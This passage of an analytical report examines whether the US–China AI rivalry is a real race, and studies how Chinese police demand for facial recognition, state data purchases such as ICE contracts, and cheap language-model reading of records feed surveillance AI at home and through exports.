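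The shortage also pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, much as the shortage of American cotton pushed British inventors to improve their spinning machines. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund argued that the controls work. She quoted the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, who said that money had never been the company's problem but chip bans were. Both views may be right, because a company can become more efficient under a shortage and still achieve less than it would have with more chips. Efficient models would have come eventually anyway, since computing is expensive everywhere.

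Industrial policy has probably changed less. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for lighter regulation, faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government purchases, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies would have built most of the data centres without the plan, because they expected customers to pay for them. Government help mainly affects where and how quickly they build. China's AI+ Initiative, a plan to spread AI through its industries, is mostly about economic growth and demographic problems. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, so China would probably have adopted something like it even without an American rival.

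Military demand is growing from a small base. The US defence department asked for about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how OpenAI and Meta opened their models to military users in 2024 and Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The underlying models would exist without these customers, since the defence department's 2024 request was less than half a percent of what the four biggest-spending technology companies invested in 2025. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that commercial firms innovate mainly in response to business opportunities and not geopolitical pressure.

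Rivalry matters much more for the military versions. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and no civilian market would have produced such drones. However, rivalry does not determine the terms on which companies supply these tools, and the Pentagon and Anthropic openly disputed those terms.

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies and 17 in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, and from AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and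 not directed at any country.

China would presumably have kept its defence agents to itself under any rules, so the draft rules are more likely to change how Chinese companies sell ordinary AI abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an application programming interface, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's own computers. If the rules take effect in this form, companies will have a reason to keep their models in China and sell access to them.

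Rivalry can also affect how carefully companies test what they build. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes the president's explanation that "we're leading China" and nothing should get in the way. Trump signed a weaker version twelve days later. It is hard to know how much the rivalry mattered, since David Sacks, a former White House adviser with investments in the industry, also opposed the order. The industry's wish to avoid regulation might have weakened it even without the rivalry.

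American chip policy shows that rivalry with China leaves much undecided. Eight months after banning sales of the H20 chip to China, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Anthropic has cited competition with China as a reason to restrict chip exports. But David Sacks cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. The rivalry made it very likely that Washington would have some policy on chips, but the choice of policy seems to have depended on the officials in charge and the companies they listened to.

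### Whether there is a race

Two countries competing in AI are in a race only if arriving first brings a large reward. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are not on the same path. American companies lead in the most advanced models and in computing power. Chinese companies may do better at spreading slightly weaker but cheaper systems around the world and at putting AI into factories and machines. Kahl expects leadership to be split unevenly, with no overall winner.

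Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the supposed race for decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, a "dangerous fiction". Transformer, drawing on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, points out that China's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI. The country's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to centralise control of computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. The lack of centralisation is better evidence than the documents, because a government could leave a secret goal out of a published plan but would struggle to hide a reorganisation of its data centres.

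American companies have often used the idea of a race to promote their interests. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute says industry used the same argument against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. Nvidia, which would lose sales under chip controls, promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that every nation should have its own AI, and presumably hopes to supply the chips.

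The rivalry could still be real, since companies can profit from a story whether or not it is true. Kahl agrees that the two countries are competing, but he and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that there are at least five separate races, including one to integrate AI into national security organisations. For many practical uses, the best American and Chinese models are also close enough that either side could reasonably imagine the lead changing hands.

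The military stakes are real too, at least over the long run. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land, largely because industrialisation had changed the basis of military power (Foreign Affairs, 2023). According to the Cairo Review's essay, however, the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. That may be true, but China's draft controls refer to AI agents for national defence, so the government evidently expects to use the technology militarily.

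China's different strategy may also reflect its circumstances more than its goals. According to Foreign Affairs, American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power would be unwise to put all its resources into training the largest model, even if it wanted AGI just as much. The heads of DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies say they want AGI. If chips became plentiful in China, the two countries' strategies might converge.

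The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a lead would last. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own.

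Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. They also doubt that an AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a permanent one, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the limits. This argument is reasonable, but AI now does enough of the work on its successors that nobody should be very confident in it. There is strong evidence for a long-term rivalry and much weaker evidence that a lead of a few months would decide it, though still enough that a government could not ignore the possibility.

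### How a false belief can start a race

Even if neither country began by racing, each might start because it believed the other had. Suppose two governments can each race or hold back, and value the outcomes as follows:

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both governments would most like to hold back together, which is worth 4 to each. But if p is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, so racing is better whenever p is above one third. If each government wrongly puts the chance at 40 percent, it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back, so both race and get 2 instead of 4. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right.

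Arbel and Tokson write that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. Foreign Affairs had already warned in 2019 that the perception of a race, more than the danger of falling behind, would lead countries to deploy unsafe systems. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America offers a small piece of evidence from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which took place just as the AI Action Plan came out. Sacks recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

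The belief could also cause a war. The Cairo Review's essay points out that Taiwan makes the advanced chips American companies use. If Beijing thought those companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

But correcting false beliefs helps only if both governments would rather hold back together than race alone. If racing alone were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, each government would race whatever it expected the other to do. People who think the first country to build AGI will dominate the world believe the governments are in this second situation. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, they also commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. That claim needs separate evidence, and China's published plans and failure to centralise computing power count against it. A government that accepts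 the claim without checking may help to make it true.

### Electricity and the case for haste

Haste makes sense only if AI changes the military balance quickly. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose theory treats military and economic competition as a powerful force in history, examine how long electricity took to change that balance. Practical generators appeared in the 1870s, and many people expected them to lead to terrifying weapons. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would fight with waves of electricity that consumed everything for hundreds of miles, but no such weapon arrived.

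Electricity instead changed warfare through many less dramatic uses, including searchlights, telephones, radio, and systems for aiming and firing a ship's guns together. Even experts foresaw little of this. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and spent years promoting electricity in the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Radar, one of electricity's most important military uses, did not become widespread until the 1940s.

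The delay came largely from people and organisations. Armed forces needed electricians, but most good ones preferred civilian jobs. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

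Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a broad civilian industry behind it. The Russian armed forces paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought a great deal of electricity, but Russia had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt its messages. The Germans learned its marching orders and captured about 100,000 men. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. This suggests that general backwardness or a dislike of new technology does not fully explain Russia's failure with electricity.

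If AI followed the same timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. A government that skipped safety tests to gain three months would be taking a serious risk for very little. It would do better to train many engineers and help ordinary businesses use AI, neither of which requires releasing a model before testing is finished.

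Ding and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on one historical case, and note that AI differs from electricity in important ways, including its potential to act autonomously. The most important difference may be that AI can already write software and do some of the research needed to put it to use, whereas electricity could not train electricians or redesign a factory. That could shorten the delay considerably. Armies would still need time to build weapons, test them and persuade officers to trust them, though those already at war can do some of this quickly, as they have with drones in Ukraine.

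## How police demand in China fed AI innovation

During the 2010s, Chinese police bought large amounts of facial recognition software. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used records of these purchases to test whether a government's efforts to control protest can also speed up AI innovation. They argue that local unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition software, that the purchases reduce later unrest, and that companies with police contracts go on to write more software, some of it for private customers. If they are right, AI helps keep an autocratic government in power while that government's demand helps the AI industry grow.

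The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial recognition technology and looked for them in nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with these companies, and 1,095 of the companies won at least one. To measure unrest, the researchers took 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They counted software using a national register in which Chinese firms must record new products and major upgrades.

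### From protests to police purchases

Police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area that typically covers a city and its surroundings. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters. This timing suggests police were reacting to the unrest, but something else, such as rapid economic change, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases.

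Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the two explanations. Suppose people in two cities are ready to protest on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one. The storm has nothing to do with police budgets, so if police in the dry city later buy more facial recognition, the protest is the likely reason. The researchers used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements best predicted local unrest on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Bad weather could also affect purchases by harming the local economy, but the result barely changed when they accounted for local income and government revenue.

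When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely figures vary), police purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher. The weather-based estimates were between 0.35 and 0.38, but they depend on how a computer randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was only 0.24.

According to the paper's summary statistics, the average prefecture had 2.4 incidents of unrest and 1.7 police contracts for facial recognition per quarter. The 0.20 estimate implies roughly one extra contract for every 27 extra incidents, so unrest would explain about 5 percent of the average prefecture's police purchases in the following quarter. Even the highest weather-based estimate implies only about 10 percent. Most purchases must have had other causes, which may include a lasting fear of unrest that does not vary with each quarter's protests.

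Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers and assigning a larger share of new hires to desk jobs. This makes it less likely that they bought the software for show.

The data cover hundreds of prefectures under different officials, and those who faced unrest tended to respond in the same way. This comes closer than most evidence to showing a structural pressure. But the officials all answered to the same national leadership, so the study cannot show what local police would have bought under different leaders in Beijing.

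### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy more facial recognition where they expect unrest, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead studied times when local weather and unrest elsewhere made a protest likely. In a prefecture with an average stock of police facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation improvement in conditions for protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. In places with large stocks of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the increase was more than half smaller. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

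MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes Martin Beraja, one of the economists, as saying that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest". This is the weakest part of the argument. The estimated reduction of a quarter is borderline statistically significant in the simplest analysis and somewhat clearer when the researchers account for population.

A more serious problem is that facial recognition was not distributed at random. Police who buy it may also recruit informants, read chat groups or detain organisers, and any of these could prevent a protest. The researchers tested the broader possibility that places which buy AI are better governed. Facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect on unrest, which counts against that explanation. But the estimates for police and non-police purchases are both imprecise enough that the difference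 between them could plausibly be due to chance. Accounting for police hiring did not weaken the result for police purchases, but the researchers had no data on informants or detentions.

The measure of unrest may also be inaccurate. A local government that controls its streets better may also keep more protests out of the news, so GDELT would record fewer protests even if just as many took place. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. They add that protests, demands and threats all show a similar pattern, even though they differ in political sensitivity. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

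### What the contracts did for companies

To study innovation, the researchers looked at companies whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They treated these contracts as politically motivated, although no contract states its motive. Two years after the contract, the companies had produced about 49 percent more software than before, beyond the industry's general growth.

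Companies that win police contracts may simply be better companies, or may gain political connections that help them in other ways. Beraja and colleagues therefore also compared them with companies whose first contract came from a different public body in a place with as much unrest.

| Extra software products after two years | All | Commercial | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a politically motivated police contract | 10.7 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
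| Same, with unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Police contract compared with other public contract | 9.8 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Same, adjusted for company size and contract value | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |

The total includes software whose type of customer is unclear. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford brief on an earlier version of the study, reports similar gains of about four commercial and three government products.

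The last row of the table shows that adjusting for contract value removes more than half of the advantage of a police contract, and what remains is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers used weather to predict unrest, the adjusted advantage was still about four products and was statistically significant. They also point out that the adjustment removes one of the ways a contract helps a company, since money pays for engineers. That is a fair reply to the question of whether police contracts help companies at all, but it is less helpful for judging whether they offer something that other contracts of the same value do not.

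Counting products is also a crude way to measure innovation. A new version of a shop's face scanner counts as much as a major advance, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of these products are small inventions. But the results held when they counted only major releases, and also when they counted only software that recognises faces in video, which is harder than recognising them in photographs. The algorithm that sorted products by customer was right about 72 percent of the time, so the separate counts of commercial and government software are less certain than the total number of products.

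The gains would matter less if the contracts had merely taken business or engineers from other companies. The researchers found no sign of this among facial recognition companies that never won a contract. These companies produced about 24 more products over two years if their home prefecture had experienced unrest, though this estimate is very uncertain. This increase is more than twice the gain for the companies that won contracts, so it seems too large to be a side effect of those contracts. A more likely explanation is that fast-growing cities have both more protests and more software companies.

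### Video that money cannot easily buy

A police contract can give a company data as well as money. Facial recognition improves when trained on many images of the same people from different angles, which street cameras record. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A private company would struggle to collect similar data on its own because it cannot put cameras on every street.

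Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, argue that companies can reuse this material. An algorithm that has learned to follow a suspect from one street camera to the next can, with some changes, follow a shopper around a store. The company may not need to keep the police video, as long as it can keep the algorithm it trained on the video. In simplified form, their model is:

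gain in commercial software = value of the reused data or algorithms + value of new data-handling skills and tools − loss from moving engineers to police work

The gain also shrinks if police video merely replaces data the company already had. The net effect could therefore be negative, and a company that spent all its time serving the police might have fewer products to sell to anyone else.

The researchers compared police contracts that offered different amounts of data. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median by the time of the contract, and data-scarce if it had bought fewer. Of the companies whose first contract came from the police, 387 had a data-rich contract and 532 had a data-scarce one. All of them had police contracts, so the comparison removes any advantage that comes from working for the police in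 general.

| Extra products after three years | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The difference equals 20 percent of companies' earlier commercial output and 52 percent of their earlier government output. About a quarter of the commercial gain after a data-rich contract is associated with the richer data. That share probably understates how much data matters, since data-scarce contracts also bring some data. The difference in commercial software took time to appear. After 18 months it was only 0.5 products and could have been due to chance.

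The companies that won data-rich contracts were older and had already written more software. They had raised more capital, about $35 million on average, compared with $20 million for the others. To account for these differences, the researchers compared each company with its own past, and they found no difference in growth between the two groups before the contracts. The result held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, left out companies working in their home province, and accounted for contract value and local wealth.

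However, one of their other arguments fails. They find a similar result when they compare police contracts with other public contracts, and they say the same bias could not explain both results because better-funded companies tend to win the police contracts but not the data-rich ones. Their own table of company characteristics shows better-funded companies winning both.

The main gap in the evidence is that Beraja and colleagues used the number of cameras to infer what video each company received, which they never observed. Two findings make the inference more believable. More companies competed for data-rich contracts and they bid lower prices, as one would expect if they valued the data. Companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data. Companies' earlier experience with such software explained very little of the commercial gain, which suggests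 that most of that gain came from reusing the data or the algorithms.

### Which companies grew and what they made

Police demand helped some companies, including those with access to the most heavily watched streets, grow much faster than others. Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, credited this research as the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial AI. The economist Avi Goldfarb told MIT News that *AI-tocracy* documents a "positive feedback loop". These are expert opinions rather than replications, but the data for both studies are public, so other researchers can check the results.

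Before their first contracts, companies had produced on average about 1.5 commercial products for every government one. The products they added after a politically motivated contract had almost the same ratio, so these contracts made companies larger without shifting them away from commercial products. Richer data, by contrast, raised government output proportionally much more than commercial output. The government software that companies added after politically motivated contracts also included more surveillance tools.

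Police contracts also stimulated commercial software in places without much recent unrest, though the effect was perhaps slightly smaller. The benefit to companies therefore came from police demand in general. A city that bought facial recognition to catch thieves would have helped its supplier about as much as one responding to protests.

Neither study shows whether police demand for facial recognition reduced work on other kinds of AI in China. Engineers who improve facial recognition cannot spend the same hours on medical imaging, but the researchers had no data on companies outside facial recognition. In an earlier version of the companion study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) concluded from a model of directed technical change that a surveillance state's demand may increase growth while distorting innovation and drawing resources away from other work.

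Facial recognition would almost certainly exist without the Chinese police. In *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) note that the technology was already in wide commercial use in China and elsewhere by the early 2020s. The police influenced which companies led the market, how many products they made and how many of those products the state could use. Governments with other priorities could use the same mechanism for other kinds of AI. Beraja and colleagues mention a British contract under which Amazon would need health service data to develop medical AI and could then use what it learned in commercial products.

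The findings come from one country and one technology during the 2010s, when facial recognition was improving quickly and depended on images that the state controlled. They also concern local unrest, which may be much easier to prevent than a national crisis. In late 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid-19 lockdowns, despite years of police investment in surveillance. According to Ryan and colleagues, police traced protesters even though they had covered their faces, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* observes that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Both observations are consistent with surveillance making protest riskier and more difficult, but not impossible. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's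 political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

### Language models in policing and censorship

Since 2025, Chinese police have been adding language models to their surveillance systems. That February, Hangzhou announced that its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city, had started using DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu Province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help decide where to send officers.

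Prosecutors and courts also use AI. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using the language model of iFlyTek, a company that began in voice recognition and now sells to police, courts and prisons. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants probation when the AI recommends prison must explain why and complete an approval form. Defence lawyers cannot examine how another of the city's systems, developed by iFlyTek, reaches its recommendations.

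Ryan and colleagues drew much of this from official announcements, state media and procurement documents, and warn that agencies and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate. They also judge that the city surveillance systems are still at an early stage in using generative AI. The announcements are therefore better evidence of what officials want than of what the software can do. The evidence on how Shanghai assesses suspects is stronger, because two academics with inside access confirmed that one system weighed more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

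Police demand has probably mattered less for language models than it did for facial recognition. A company needs street video to follow faces across a city, but it can collect most of the text for a language model without police help. Police bureaus began connecting DeepSeek's model to their cameras and files after the company had released it. Government records may still help companies build specialised products. Shanghai's prosecutors, for example, began training models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. Testing whether such work leads to better commercial software would require records of contracts and products like those for facial recognition.

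Censorship also creates demand, because the state can make private companies pay for it. Chinese law requires online platforms to remove forbidden content themselves, and developing software for this is expensive. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built such systems and sell them to smaller companies. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Fergus Ryan, describes China as using AI "at scale" to censor and monitor people. That description fits online censorship better than the new police tools. Companies still need people to interpret satire and coded language, though, and ASPI's review of more than 100 job advertisements found employers asking for "political acumen". Platforms would buy some of this software even without political censorship, since Baidu's version also screens for pornography and advertising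 abuse, but the law enlarges the market and adds political speech to what the software must find.

State demand has made the clearest difference in minority languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot analyse public opinion well in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, and companies have little reason to improve them because the market is small. The Chinese government is funding models for these languages, and for Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling what people communicate in them.

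More repression does not always produce better data, however. When police install more cameras, companies get more faces to learn from. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from when censors delete more criticism and people stop writing it. Censors could use posts from X or Facebook instead, but people inside China often discuss politics very differently, using coded expressions that seldom appear on foreign platforms.

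## How surveillance tools spread through research, markets and borders

Chinese police contracts helped facial recognition companies grow, but the methods behind their products draw heavily on published research, much of it American. Companies in other countries have built up huge stores of personal data without any police contract. State demand contributes to the spread of surveillance tools, but much more in some places than in others.

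### From papers to patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) examines how research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, contributes to surveillance. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers presented at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

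Six of the researchers read a sample of 100 papers from 2010 onwards and 100 patents citing those papers. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology extracts.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces and eyes | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
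| Other personal data, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

They also looked for any technology that would leave all the data under the control of the person it described, and found none.

A computer then searched the whole collection of patents for words that suggest surveillance. Half of the 1990s papers that led to any patent led to at least one surveillance patent, compared with 79 percent of those from the 2010s. The number of papers that led to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, mostly because about 3.5 times as many papers led to patents of any kind in the later decade.

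The change in the share is also less certain than it looks, because the word list is very broad. A patent counted if it contained any of 57 words and phrases, including "surveillance" and "prison" but also "hand", "office" and "recommend", so a patent for a robot hand that sorts screws would count. Kalluri and colleagues did check ten patents for each word and removed unreliable words such as "store". But a paper counted if even one patent citing it counted, so the share could have risen just because patents became longer or cited more research. The documents that people read are a better guide, although they cannot show a change since the 1990s.

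A more basic objection is that analysing images of people is not always surveillance. A self-driving car has to detect pedestrians so it can brake, but it doesn't need to know who they are. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, replied in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that such a car still films people without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage. This is true, but a car that deleted its footage within seconds would detect pedestrians just as well. The study shows convincingly that computer vision research is mostly useful for observing people, but it provides much less evidence about how many people are being watched.

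It also can't separate state demand from commercial demand, because its word list mixes "army" with "advertisement". Microsoft ranked first among institutions producing this research, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, according to Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences. They found that 44 percent had documented connections with military or surveillance applications, and about 30 percent of these did not disclose the connections publicly. The 44 percent includes conglomerates for which such work is a sideline.

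Garcia and Katirai also note that the American military paid for much of the early work on AI, but private interests have since replaced it as the main driver of research. Commercial demand would therefore probably support most of today's computer vision research even if police and armies bought nothing. State customers have more influence later, when a company decides whether to turn a method for detecting bodies into a product for tracking suspects.

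### Data collected for profit

The best-known account of why companies collect so much personal data is *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff. Google at first used records of people's searches to improve its results. After the dot-com crash its investors wanted profits, and Google found that the same records could help predict which advertisements people would click on. Advertisers paid for these predictions, and the records became the basis of Google's business. More data, and more kinds of data, improved the predictions, so companies began collecting people's locations, conversations and habits at home. They then tried to steer people's behaviour, because influencing behaviour makes it easier to predict.

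Zuboff does not think any of this was inevitable. In her account, particular people at one company invented the business model, and others adopted it because it was so profitable. That describes an incidental factor followed by a structural pressure. She also thinks the state helped, because after the September 2001 attacks American officials lost interest in new privacy laws and became much more interested in what companies could find out.

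An agency needs only commercial records to find out where someone lives, even if the writer Cory Doctorow is right that companies exaggerate how well they can predict and steer people for advertisers. American agencies also have a legal reason to buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not cover data they buy.

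Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations in the United States, is a major buyer of surveillance tools. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a $125 million contract to monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before it happens. When ICE asked companies what they could offer, it listed proprietary data, court and property records, social media posts, international travel and geolocation.

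ICE had previously bought a similar service from the defence company CACI, under a contract that ran from September 2020 to March 2025. It also required the capacity to monitor a million people, and cost about $106 million, or roughly $24 a year for each person. The contract began in Donald Trump's first term and continued throughout Joe Biden's presidency, which suggests that demand for the service doesn't depend much on who is president, although that may greatly affect how officials use the results.

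Cox (2026) reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that ICE also plans to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for data it can feed into a platform made by Palantir, a data analysis company. Another Palantir system, ELITE, combines data from private suppliers and government agencies to help ICE find neighbourhoods to target.

Most of the underlying records would exist without ICE. Lawyers, banks and insurers pay to search court, property and credit files, and advertisers pay for location data. Wilkinson reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has spent $71.7 million with the Thomson Reuters unit, while the parent company's revenue was about $7 billion in 2024 alone. But the state also pays to have all these sources combined into continuous alerts about a million people, a service no insurer needs.

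### The falling cost of reading

Records are of little use to an agency if nobody has time to read them. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it planned to buy a system from Pen-Link, a Nebraska company, that would combine live wiretaps, call records, emails, financial records and social media. Wriston and Barragán (2026) report in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* that agents could search billions of records by asking an AI assistant questions in plain English.

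A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an agency holds 10,000 words a day for each of a million people, from their messages, emails and transcribed calls. Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. Prices differ widely between models, so assume a price of $1 per million tokens:

cost per person per year = (10,000 ÷ 0.75) × 365 × ($1 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ $4.87

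A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read one day's text. At $30 an hour, that would cost $20 a day.

| Reader | Cost per person monitored, per year | Cost for a million people, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | $7,300 | $7.3 billion |
| Language model, at the assumed price | $4.87 | $4.9 million |

The model is about 1,500 times cheaper, and would still be 150 times cheaper if it cost ten times as much. Having people read everything would take more than 83,000 readers working eight hours a day without a day off, which is close to the full-time staff of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, in 1989. The model's $4.87 is a fifth of what ICE paid CACI per person, but it excludes the cost of obtaining, transcribing and storing the text.

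A model can read cheaply and still reach unreliable conclusions. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning a serious crime, and the model correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,090 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would be planning a serious crime. Patrick Eddington, one of the critics Wilkinson interviewed, said that most research shows nobody can consistently predict who will become a criminal. An agency that wants convictions would have to pay people to check thousands of false alarms, though a government that mainly wants to frighten its critics might skip the checks.

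State demand has probably done little to lower these costs, since companies developed language models mainly for other customers. The cost of reading records used to give privacy some protection, even where the law was weak. If that protection disappears, privacy will depend much more on the rules about which records an agency may obtain and search.

### What governments buy from China and the United States

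Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who wrote *AI-tocracy*, have also studied international trade in surveillance AI. Their 2025 paper *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* identifies 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. Many were for "smart city" systems, which governments can use to monitor public places. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China had 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

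| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, mostly from exporters other than China and the United States. They are also richer, so Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the size of each economy and its distance from the exporter. After that adjustment, weak democracies and autocracies were about 4 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy other advanced technologies, such as robots, from a given country, but almost equally likely to buy surveillance AI. Their demand for surveillance AI is unusual only relative to their demand for other advanced technologies.

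The difference between China and the United States as exporters is clearer. Compared with its other advanced exports, China's surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese aid did not explain the difference, and neither did three American companies' policies of refusing certain sales, because the Chinese pattern was similar, though weaker, before the first of those policies in 2018. American companies might not disclose deals with autocrats, but China still differed from other exporters when the researchers left out the United States.

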